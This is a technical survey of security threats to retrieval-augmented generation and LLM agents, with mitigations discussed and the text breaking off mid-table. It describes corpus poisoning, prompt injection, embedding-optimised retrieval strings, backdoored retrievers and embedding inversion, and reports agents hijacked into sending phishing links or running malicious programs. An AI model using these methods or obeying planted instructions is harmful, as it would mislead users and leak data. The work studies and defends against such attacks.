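# Security threats to retrieval-augmented generation and multi-step LLM agents, and their mitigations

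## How retrieval and agents work, and where outside text enters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question, and a large language model answers from them. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. Many products now do both. The two designs share a security problem. They read text written by people other than the owner and the user, which gives those people some influence over the system's answers and actions.

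The example used throughout is a company's help-desk assistant for staff and customers. It answers questions using an internal wiki, which any employee can edit, and email sent to the support address. Resolved email threads go into the same searchable store as the wiki, so the assistant can retrieve earlier answers when similar questions come up. It can also open tickets and send messages.

### From document to answer

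Models on their own often invent facts, which is one reason to have them look things up. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) add two more in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The training data did not include a company's private documents, and the model has no information about events after training.

Before anyone asks a question, software collects the documents into a corpus, here the wiki pages and the old email threads. It splits them into passages, since a whole manual covers too many subjects to match any one question well. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A vector database stores the embeddings and finds the ones nearest to the embedding of a query.

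When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers too. The retriever, the component that ranks the corpus against the query, then scores each passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

score(q, d) = cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction affects the score. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and those at right angles score 0. Under the top-k rule, the retriever sorts the passages by score and returns the k highest, where k is usually small.

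In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the query "sweet love" gives the document "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" a score of 0.747 and "Sweet sorrow" a score of 0.0779, so with k = 1 only the first document reaches the model. The example uses weighted word counts (sparse retrieval). Most RAG systems apply the same formula to embeddings (dense retrieval).

Two features of this calculation matter for security. First, the score measures how closely a passage resembles the question and ignores whether the passage is true, how old it is and who wrote it. Second, a passage only has to score higher than the others, however poor they are, and the plain top-k rule returns k passages even when none is any good.

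Software then pastes the k passages into the prompt along with the company's instructions and the user's question, and the model generates an answer. An employee who asks how to reset a VPN password might get a reply based on two wiki pages and an email thread.

### The agent loop

Classic RAG retrieves once and then generates. In an agent, retrieval is one of several tools, and the model determines when to search and what query to use. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the tool-calling loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the prompt to the model, which outputs either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list files. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final message, and a single turn can involve hundreds of tool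 calls.

The prompt therefore grows, and each new prompt contains the old one in full. A sentence that enters at step two is still part of the input at step twenty, unless the program has run short of room in the context window (the maximum amount of text the model can process at once) and replaced the history with a condensed version. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agentic retrieval, write the process as an update rule. If M is the agent's working memory at step t and o the result that comes back from a search, then

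Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}

and the model picks its next action on the basis of Mₜ₊₁. The rule adds observations without sorting them by who wrote them.

Working memory ends with the session, but many agents also have long-term memory, which is kept between sessions and often works like RAG over the agent's own history. For example, the help-desk assistant might save a note that a certain customer uses an old version of the product. An attacker can plant false notes in this memory to affect later sessions (memory poisoning).

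Larger systems divide the work among several agents. At the help desk, one agent might sort incoming mail and pass a summary to another, which writes the replies. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, raises a question that doesn't arise with a single agent, which is how much an agent should trust an instruction from a peer compared with one from the coordinating agent. In the help-desk example, the second agent sees only the first agent's summary, not the stranger's email it was based on.

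### The two trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of a system. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) marks two in the RAG pipeline. The first is where outside documents enter storage, where they persist. The second is where retrieved passages enter the prompt and can directly influence the output.

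At the help desk, text crosses the first boundary when an employee saves a wiki edit or a solved email thread is added to the archive. It crosses the second when the system adds retrieved passages to the prompt. Corpus poisoning exploits the first crossing. An example is a false wiki page about password resets, which does no harm until the system retrieves it for a question and adds it to the prompt. Indirect prompt injection exploits the second crossing, for example through instructions to the assistant in a customer's email.

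When an assistant opens a new email with its mail tool, the text goes straight into the prompt, so it doesn't need to be in storage or have a high similarity score. Chu observes that agents typically take in tool outputs without explicitly marking how far to trust them. Most deployments are meant to give the developer the most authority, followed by the operator, the user and finally the outside environment, but most implementations in effect give text from the environment high trust.

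### One stream of text

A model receives the whole prompt as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers label the parts of the prompt. In Codex, every item has one of four roles, which Bolin lists in falling order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a further role for tool output, which a model should take into account but never obey. However, the labels are part of the same sequence, and nothing enforces them beyond a tendency to follow them that the model acquired in training.

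Older software has a better defence against the same problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never runs the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He prefers to class a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone who lacks them can steer it into using.

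Models distinguish the roles of text partly by its style. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activity of several models, using identical passages under different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the traces that labels leave. In a conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, and 83% when every label was removed. When style and label conflicted, the classifiers' results followed style.

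Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, found a related failure with no attacker present. They gave 20 models 300 editing jobs in which a user pastes in a text and then types a stray remark on the line below. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, from 7.7% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B to 66.7% for OLMo-2-32B. In one case, "I barely slept last night" ended up, reworded, in a technical question meant for strangers. Putting a blank line before the remark did not significantly reduce the rate for any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text cut it from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers reduced both rates to zero, though Mistral Small 3.2 stayed at 12%. The remarks requested nothing, so these figures are not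 attack rates. They suggest that models infer an unmarked boundary from content, and that marking it does not eliminate every error.

Could better training remove the remainder? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove a limit. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate it can reach is

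P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Any overlap means some error. At the model's input there is always overlap, because a word such as "please" has the same vector whoever typed it. Deeper in the network the representations also reflect context, and there the proof assumes overlap rather than deriving it. That assumption is the weakest link, although the published record of successful attacks makes it plausible.

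The theorem also concerns guarantees and does not specify how large the error is. If TV were 0.98, for example, the observer would be wrong once in a hundred times. The theorem covers only systems that make their control decisions inside the shared stream. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and designs in which an outside program decides whether a tool may run.

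Experience suggests that models can resist hijacking some of the time, but not reliably. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 frontier models. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and more capable models were not always more robust.

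### What attackers can reach and what they can harm

Attackers differ in the access they have. Query access lets someone question the system and read its replies, as any help desk customer can. Write access to the corpus lets someone add or change documents. Every employee has write access through the wiki, and in this design customers have it too, because their solved threads enter the archive. Someone can have write access without query access. For example, a supplier whose documents the company imports may never see the system's answers.

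Attackers also differ in how much they know about the retriever. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, while a grey-box attacker also knows the architecture. A white-box attacker has full access to the components, including the embedding model, and can work out how a passage will rank before planting it. Chu adds supply-chain attackers, who compromise a model or tool before the company installs it.

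Attackers' aims also vary in scope. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates fixed targets from aggregate ones by whether the attacker knows the target questions beforehand. An attacker with a fixed target might change the answer to "How do I reset my VPN password?", while one with an aggregate target might slant every future answer about a competitor's product. Of the 64 attack studies in the survey, 31 concern aggregate effects, including the bulk extraction of a corpus.

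The harms fall under the traditional headings of information security, and Xu and colleagues define each for RAG:

- **Integrity**: the system produces, retrieves or acts on content of the attacker's choosing. The assistant sends staff to a fake login page.
- **Availability**: the system refuses or fails to answer legitimate questions. The assistant stops answering anything about refunds.
- **Confidentiality**: the attacker infers or extracts protected material from the store. The assistant quotes one customer's thread to another.

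Tools make every category of threat more serious, because a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. For example, an assistant that can send messages can leak the customer list.

### Attack success rate

Most tests in this field report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If 30 of 100 hostile emails get the assistant to forward a private ticket, the rate is 30%. Rates from different papers are often not comparable.

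One reason is the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine tests of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse), but the arithmetic applies to any attack. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A 1% chance becomes 98% over 392 tries. Their figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% with 392 responses per goal to choose from, while its rival scored 31% with one.

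The choice of test goals matters too. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work, so a model could lose marks for giving a harmless answer. Then there is the judge, usually another model, that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

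where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their illustration, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. Across five hijacking tasks, the average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the rate over 25 attempts would be almost 100%, so repetition must have helped little on some tasks. The average also doesn't reflect severity, since sending an innocuous email and running a malicious program each counted as one success. In an office-work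 test, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that red-teamers developed for this particular model reached 81%. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, so later sections give more weight to adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it.

In scenarios like CAISI's, the agent encounters the hostile text in the course of its task, so the measured success rate also leaves out attempts that never reach the agent. At the help desk, an archived email must first enter the store and rank among the top k for somebody's question. If that happens one time in ten, an 80% success rate in the laboratory corresponds to 8% per email. That may still be enough for an attacker who can send a hundred emails for free.

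## Planting false documents in the corpus

Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents so that a RAG system gives the answer an attacker wants, or no answer. Suppose someone with write access to the help desk's corpus wants the assistant to send anyone who asks about resetting a VPN password to a fake login page. They can only add a document and wait for someone to ask, because they can't change the model, the retriever or the company's instructions.

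### The retrieval and generation conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, split the attacker's problem into two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the planted document ranks among the top k for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when it reads the document. For a single planted document, the chance of success is then roughly

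success ≈ r × g

where r is the chance that the retriever returns the document, and g is the chance that the model gives the chosen answer once it has the document. If either is close to zero, so is the product.

At the help desk, a false VPN address at the bottom of a wiki page about parking permits would fail the first condition because the page would score poorly against questions about passwords, so the model would never receive it. A page that only repeats the question would rank very high but fail the second condition. It contains no answer, so the model would take one from the official VPN page retrieved alongside it.

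Zou and colleagues tested both kinds of failure on three public sets of questions, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions (NQ) pairs real Google searches with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA has 5.2 million passages and questions that require combining several documents. MS-MARCO pairs Bing searches with 8.8 million web passages. Documents containing only the target question took all five retrieved places, but the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 2% to 6% of the questions. Text optimised to steer the model but not to be retrieved did not reach the prompt, and the system gave the chosen answer to 1% to 2% of the questions.

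Early attacks of this kind met only the retrieval condition. In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to a retriever could craft meaningless strings that the retriever would return for a wide range of questions. When Zou and colleagues reran that attack against full RAG systems, the retriever returned the strings almost every time, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 1% to 3% of the questions.

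The retrieval condition is easier to meet than it may seem. Zou and colleagues also planted false passages written only to mislead the model, with nothing added to raise their rank. These passages were on topic, which was enough to produce the chosen answer for 57% of the MS-MARCO questions, 69% of the NQ questions and all of the HotpotQA questions. An employee who writes a plausible but wrong wiki page, even by mistake, may have done most of what the attack requires.

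### Five documents per question

PoisonedRAG meets both conditions by design. In the black-box version of the attack, the attacker can't read the corpus, query the model or see inside the retriever. Zou and colleagues picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question, and planted five documents for each one. The system retrieved five passages and answered with PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model. It gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from NQ, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. With seven other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the rates ranged from 88% to 98%. Full access to the retriever made little difference with PaLM 2, since the black-box documents already ranked high.

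The attack is also hard to notice. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 other NQ questions. It retrieved planted documents for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. A company that tested its assistant with ordinary questions would probably see nothing wrong.

However, the attacker planted five documents and the system retrieved five, so on NQ 96% of the passages that reached the model were planted. The headline result therefore largely shows that a model repeats a claim found in all its sources, which is what RAG is supposed to make it do. When the system retrieved 50 passages instead, about a tenth of them planted, the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high for such a small share of the evidence.

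### One document per question

Five new wiki pages about VPN passwords might attract attention. A single page is less conspicuous, but the model may receive it alongside up to four other passages, some of which may give the correct answer. This makes the generation condition much harder to meet, because a false document that produces the attacker's answer when it is the only passage may fail to do so when an accurate one is also present.

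*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an attack called CorruptRAG. The attacker has the same black-box access as before but also knows the correct answer, which is often easy to find out by asking the system. The planted text presents this answer as out of date. One version of the attack fills in a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the text as ordinary prose. In tests on the same three corpora, with 100 questions each and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, planting one document per question succeeded 84% to 98% of the time. Black-box PoisonedRAG, limited to one document per question, succeeded 52% to 83% of the time.

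CorruptRAG exploits a model's tendency to favor a document that is described as newer than the others. This tendency is usually sensible, because company wikis are full of old procedures and an assistant that ignored notices of changes would be less useful. In this attack, however, the only evidence that the planted document is newer comes from the document itself.

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that relies on apparent authority. It plants a single document that covers every element of the question and how they relate, and that presents the false answer as having recent, institutional backing. In black-box tests on the three corpora with six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, its average success rates were 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on NQ.

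On NQ, AuthChain did better because its document was more likely to produce the attacker's answer once retrieved (g), not because it was retrieved more often (r). The retriever returned the AuthChain document for 94% of the questions and the single PoisonedRAG document for 97%, but PoisonedRAG succeeded only 56% of the time. Dividing success by retrieval gives a g of about 83% for AuthChain and 58% for PoisonedRAG.

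The PoisonedRAG and AuthChain studies both counted an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen answer appeared anywhere in the response. This can overstate success, since a response that mentions the false answer only to reject it would count. Zou and colleagues checked the method by hand on NQ, and for the black-box attack the human scores ranged from five points lower to one point higher. The error is therefore modest for PoisonedRAG, but it could be larger for attacks that put the true and false answers side by side.

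### Documents that make the system refuse

An attacker may only want to stop the assistant from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls a document planted for this purpose a blocker. At the help desk, a blocker could stop the assistant from answering questions about refunds, for example by making the other retrieved documents look unreliable. The retrieval condition stays the same, but the generation condition is now that the model refuses to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

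Shafran and colleagues count a question as jammed if the system answers it before the blocker is added but not afterwards. Their experiments include NQ, and the system retrieves five passages per question. One form of the attack refines the blocker by testing drafts on the target system and comparing the responses. This form requires both query and write access, which customers have at the help desk, but no access to the system's internals. In a second form, a language model writes the blocker. In a third, the blocker contains an instruction to refuse, which makes the attack an indirect prompt injection.

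### A common test

Each of these attacks performed well in the paper that introduced it, on questions and settings its inventors chose. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on 13 attacks and seven defences. The benchmark has the same lead author as CorruptRAG, which does well in it. The default system retrieves five passages by cosine similarity and answers with GPT-4o mini. For each category of attack, the researchers picked 100 questions per dataset, leaving out any for which the system already gave the attacker's answer without poisoning. The retrieval figures imply that each targeted attack planted five documents per question, five times as many as CorruptRAG originally used.

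The benchmark uses five standard datasets, plus two enlarged versions of each. In the enlarged versions, the researchers added either five or 30 texts supporting the correct answer to every target question. The results on NQ, as attack success rates, were:

| Attack | Standard corpus | 5 correct texts added per question | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
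| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a model | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Blocker with an instruction | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| Blocker written by a model | 87% | 5% | 4% |
| Blocker refined by trial | 59% | 1% | 1% |

In the standard corpus, retrieval returned just one passage supporting the correct answer for most questions, which left plenty of room for planted ones. The added texts took much of that room, cutting PoisonedRAG's share of the five retrieved passages from 96% to 48% and then to 19%. Crowding is only part of the explanation, since at 48% the attack still supplied about half of what the model read but succeeded only 11% of the time. GPT-4o mini mostly answered against the planted documents when it also had solid evidence for the correct answer. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG succeeded half the time with a smaller share, 40%.

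These figures overstate the defender's advantage, though. Zhang and colleagues put the target question at the start of each added text to raise its similarity score. PoisonedRAG's black-box documents rank high because they also start with the target question. A real company doesn't know which questions an attacker will choose, and its honest documents rarely begin with the exact words a user will type. Still, the results support the broader point that a well-documented subject is harder to poison than one covered by a single page.

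An attack can do damage even when it fails to produce the attacker's chosen answer. With five correct texts added per NQ question, the system answered 98% of questions correctly without an attack and 65% under PoisonedRAG. Only 11% of the answers under attack were the attacker's, and the remaining 24% were neither correct nor the attacker's. The attack success rate excludes that 24%, though many of those answers would still count as harm for a help desk.

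PoisonedRAG's success rate on standard NQ was 62% in this test, compared with 97% in its own paper. The original test used PaLM 2, which is no longer available. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the gap to the model that writes the planted documents. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 as the writer, success against the same system rose to 84%. The rate was also 84% when GPT-4.1 answered the questions, so in this comparison the stronger model improved the planted documents but not the system's resistance to them. The researchers put the cost of the whole NQ test with GPT-4.1 at roughly $96, or about a dollar per question.

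An attack's success can also depend on how the retriever measures similarity. Three of the 13 attacks plant documents that make the system refuse any question containing a particular phrase. Two of them, BadRAG and Phantom, scored 35% and 0% on standard NQ. Switching from cosine similarity to the dot product, which doesn't divide out the lengths of the embeddings, raised those scores to 81% and 97%. A company that read only one set of results could badly misjudge its own risk.

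### Whether rerankers help

All the systems above pass the retriever's top results straight to the model. Many commercial systems first re-sort those results with a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and each candidate passage together. A retriever compares embeddings computed separately for the question and the passage, so a reranker is more likely to detect that a passage resembles the question without answering it properly.

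Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, measured the effect of reranking on 500 questions from each of NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The attacker planted five documents per question. The retriever fetched 100 candidates and the reranker kept five. The researchers trained the rerankers only on ordinary documents, with no attack examples. On NQ, with Llama 3 8B as the answering model and a small reranker called MiniLM, reranking cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. It cut the success rate of CorruptRAG's template version from 85.8% to 3.0% and that of its rewritten version from 85.0% to 27.2%.

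It is unclear how much of this is due to the reranker. Before reranking, Yang and colleagues appended the target question to every candidate, which cancels the advantage of documents that already contain it. The drop was much smaller for false passages without the question, from 37.0% to 27.6%, which suggests that appending the question caused much of the larger drop. A company that installed a reranker without this step might get less protection than in the headline results.

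Those attacks were not designed to get past rerankers, either. Yang and colleagues built an attack that was, and it succeeded 63.0% of the time without access to the reranker (black-box) and 72.2% with full access. The black-box version succeeded 91.8% of the time on the same system without a reranker, so the reranker still stopped some attacks designed to evade it. With a single planted document, the full-access version succeeded 58.6% of the time on NQ and 31.6% on MS-MARCO.

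The underlying system was weak even without an attack. It answered only 33.4% of the NQ questions correctly, or 37.4% with the reranker, under a scoring rule that looks for the answer in the first sentence of the response. A false document is more likely to determine the answer when the system often fails to find the correct one. The rates might therefore be lower in a product that works well, but the study doesn't establish whether they would be.

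### How far the laboratory results carry over

The targeted attacks described here assume that the attacker knows the question in advance, but they don't depend heavily on its exact wording. PoisonedRAG still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time when Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions. Rephrasing lowered AuthChain's success rate by at most six percentage points, and sometimes raised it on HotpotQA. So the attacker mainly has to guess the subject. At any company, it is easier to guess that someone will ask how to reset a VPN password than to predict a customer's question about an unusual billing problem.

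The attack succeeds less often in conversations. Chang and colleagues put three rounds of related dialogue before the target question and used GPT-3.5 to answer. AuthChain's success rate fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on NQ. They suspect that the earlier dialogue supplied evidence for the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues also found lower success in conversations in the benchmark. Their system rewrites the user's latest message as a self-contained question before searching. They think this moves the search away from the planted text. An attacker could anticipate these effects and plan for them, but neither test covers that case.

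A model's prior knowledge also offers some protection against plain falsehoods, but much less against documents that look official. Chang and colleagues tested this with 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents. They altered the correct answers in authentic documents and mixed these with unaltered ones. GPT-4o gave the false answer 17.9% of the time when half the documents were correct, and 2.5% of the time when three quarters were. Adding AuthChain's signs of authority raised those rates to 55.5% and 46.1%.

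This matters for private systems, because most of the published tests use public facts that the models may partly know already. A model will not have learned a particular company's VPN address from Wikipedia, so if the false page is the only one the retriever finds, the model has nothing to check it against. For this reason, the laboratory rates could be too low for a company's internal facts. However, writing to a company wiki usually requires an account, and colleagues may correct a wrong page before anyone asks the relevant question. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test private corpora, corpora with strict content checks, or open-ended questions.

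Evidence on recent models is thin. The benchmark compared ten models on NQ, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest dated from spring 2025. All were substantially vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted markedly better than the others, especially against targeted attacks, which suggests that the choice or training of the model can help. Yang and colleagues published in 2026 but used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier. None of these figures measures the success rate against a leading model of late 2026. Stronger models could be better at spotting suspicious documents, but attackers could also use them to write more convincing ones.

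In the one direct comparison, poisoning succeeded less often against an agent that searched repeatedly than against a system that searched once. Zou and colleagues gave PoisonedRAG's documents to an agent built on ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching. The black-box attack succeeded on 72% of questions from NQ, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO, compared with 91% to 99% for the system that searched once. This is probably because the agent writes its own search queries, which match the planted text less closely than the original question does and also retrieve other passages. But if an agent searches only the poisoned corpus, every search may return the same false document, in which case searching more offers no protection.

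The benchmark also includes systems that repeat retrieval or decide when to retrieve. Documents written for simple RAG still worked against many of them. A system called FLARE resisted well because it first drafts an answer from the model's own knowledge and searches only if the model assigns that draft a low probability. This helps with well-known facts but would probably do little for the VPN question, where the draft should have a low probability and trigger a search.

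In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues attacked a ReAct agent with a memory of 10,000 entries and report strong success rates for several adapted attacks. However, the attacker could set the embedding under which each planted entry was stored. This nearly guarantees retrieval, but it requires direct write access to the vector database. An attacker who can only edit a wiki page has less control. Both agent tests stopped at a wrong answer, so they don't show how often an agent would act on it, for instance by sending the fake login page to a customer.

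## Attacks on embeddings and vector databases

A false page about VPN passwords is on topic, so a retriever finds it with little help. An instruction to forward private tickets resembles no ordinary question and would normally rank too low for the model to see it. An attacker can get around this by manipulating the numbers that retrieval depends on. The usual name for this is embedding injection, but people use the term for three different attacks:

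| What the attacker manipulates | Access needed | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| A document's text, so that its embedding lands near chosen queries or near many queries | Permission to add a document, and usually a way to run the same embedding model | The similarity score, which ranks the text high though it doesn't address the question |
| The stored vectors | Write access to the vector database itself | The database's access control, and the match between each vector and its text |
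| The embedding model or retriever | Influence over its training data or over the files the company installs | The model, which places honest queries near the attacker's documents |

Any customer could try the first attack by emailing the help desk. The second would require something like a stolen database password, and the third would probably start at a supplier.

### Text written to be retrieved

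Zhong and colleagues aimed their meaningless strings at many queries at once. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues, a different team from AuthChain's, targeted chosen queries and needed less access. They point out that most earlier tests of injected instructions skipped retrieval, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when that email was the hostile one.

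In this attack, the attacker knows the user's question and adds one item to the corpus. The attacker can't read the corpus or see the embedding model's parameters, but can send text to the model and get embeddings back, as any paying customer of a commercial model can. The item combines the hostile text with a short string that moves the item's embedding closer to the question's.

The main test covered 11 public corpora, with 100 questions from each and five retrieved passages per question. The retriever never returned the hostile text without the string, but adding a string of five to ten tokens made it do so almost every time on seven of the corpora. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, though strings of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time. Each string cost as little as $0.21 to produce with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's embedding model, and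 at most $0.76 with Alibaba's.

The paper's abstract reports near-100% retrieval of the hostile text across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models, but this combines two experiments. One tested all 11 corpora with a single small open model, and the other compared the eight models on one corpus of financial questions, FiQA. On FiQA, seven models returned the hostile text every time, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returned it 90% of the time. Every figure in that comparison is a multiple of ten, which suggests it used far fewer than 100 questions.

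The attack's success depended on how closely the honest documents matched the question, while the size of the corpus made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured this match by the similarity score of the fifth-ranked honest document. On MS MARCO, that score averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. This fits the earlier finding that a well-documented subject is harder to poison.

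The attacker also has to know, or guess, which embedding model the company uses. Strings tuned to any of the other seven models worked against OpenAI's model 0% to 30% of the time, though strings tuned to OpenAI's model worked well against most of the others. Keeping the model's name secret may not help for long, because *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) presents a way to identify a retrieval system's embedding model by sending tailored queries, and reports that it works on a full RAG system.

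An attack can fail even when the hostile text is retrieved. Chang and colleagues also tested agents on the public Enron email archive, using ten questions that a model had written from one user's mail. The search tool returned the hostile email in nearly every trial. GPT-4o, working as a single agent, then sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92% to 98% of trials, but ran a malicious program in only 2% to 4%. When several agents shared the work, the rate of running the program rose to as much as 80%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

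The near-100% retrieval rate came from attacks optimised for a known question. Rephrasing the question lowered the rate by less than ten percentage points on most corpora, and did not lower it when the attacker had prepared for several phrasings. All the systems searched by embedding alone. Many companies also use keyword search or a reranker, and Chang and colleagues tested neither. Yang and colleagues found that a reranker stopped some false documents designed to evade it, so the retrieval rate would probably be lower in such systems.

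### Writing straight to the database

A similarity search compares only embeddings, not the text stored with them. Someone who can write directly to the database can therefore store any text with any vector. The text needs no special wording to be retrieved, so a person reading it would find no odd string. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' agent test had this kind of access.

After the attack, the stored vector no longer matches the text. A company should be able to detect this by re-embedding a sample of its documents with the same model and comparing the new vectors with the stored ones. An attacker with this much access can usually do worse things, though, such as deleting the official VPN page or copying the whole store.

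Attackers with write access can also use it to smuggle data out. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, describes a study in which the attacker hides stolen information inside embeddings. The proposed defence is to look for outlier vectors.

### A backdoored retriever

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a trigger appears. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, built a backdoor triggered by ordinary grammar mistakes into a dense retriever. The retriever worked normally for grammatically correct questions, but for questions with mistakes it tended to return the attacker's passages, whatever their subject.

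The attacker needed access to both the training data and the corpus. Long and colleagues altered 20% of the training examples without making any of the labels wrong, and planted 10,000 passages among 21 million from Wikipedia. The planted passages were only 0.048% of the corpus, but it would be hard to add 10,000 documents to a company wiki unnoticed.

Across five sets of questions, at least one planted passage appeared in the top five results for 9% to 52% of the questions with mistakes, but for only 0.3% to 1.5% of the correct questions. Accuracy on correct questions stayed within about a percentage point of a clean retriever's, so a company that tested the retriever only on correct questions would find nothing wrong. A different training method raised the attack's success rate on one set from 12.5% to 60%, but planted passages also appeared for 14% of the correct questions, which would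 make the backdoor easier to notice.

The experiment tested only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often a model would have passed on the attacker's content. Rewriting users' questions before the search also removed many of the mistakes that trigger the backdoor. The attack needs a fifth of the training data, which is the main reason to doubt that an outsider could carry it out against a commercial embedding model. It is a more plausible threat to a company that trains its own retriever on web data or downloads one from an unknown publisher.

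### Recovering text from its embedding

The remaining attacks read from the system. Some companies treat embeddings as anonymous, because a list of 1,536 numbers means nothing to a person, and may keep the vectors after deleting the text. Embedding inversion recovers the text from the vector. If E is the embedding model and e the stolen vector, the attacker looks for a text x that makes

cos(E(x), e)

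as close to 1 as possible. Few sensible sentences share nearly the same embedding, so a text that scores very high is often the original or close to it.

According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Song and Raghunathan showed in 2020 that an embedding reveals which words a text contains, but not their order. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, in which one trained model guesses the text and a second repeatedly corrects the guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the target embedding. Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, but this figure, which is still widely quoted, comes from its best setting and older embedding models.

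For newer commercial models, Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text to invert OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, along with an older open model called GTR-base. They tested 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long. The share recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces, was:

| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
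|---|---|---|---|
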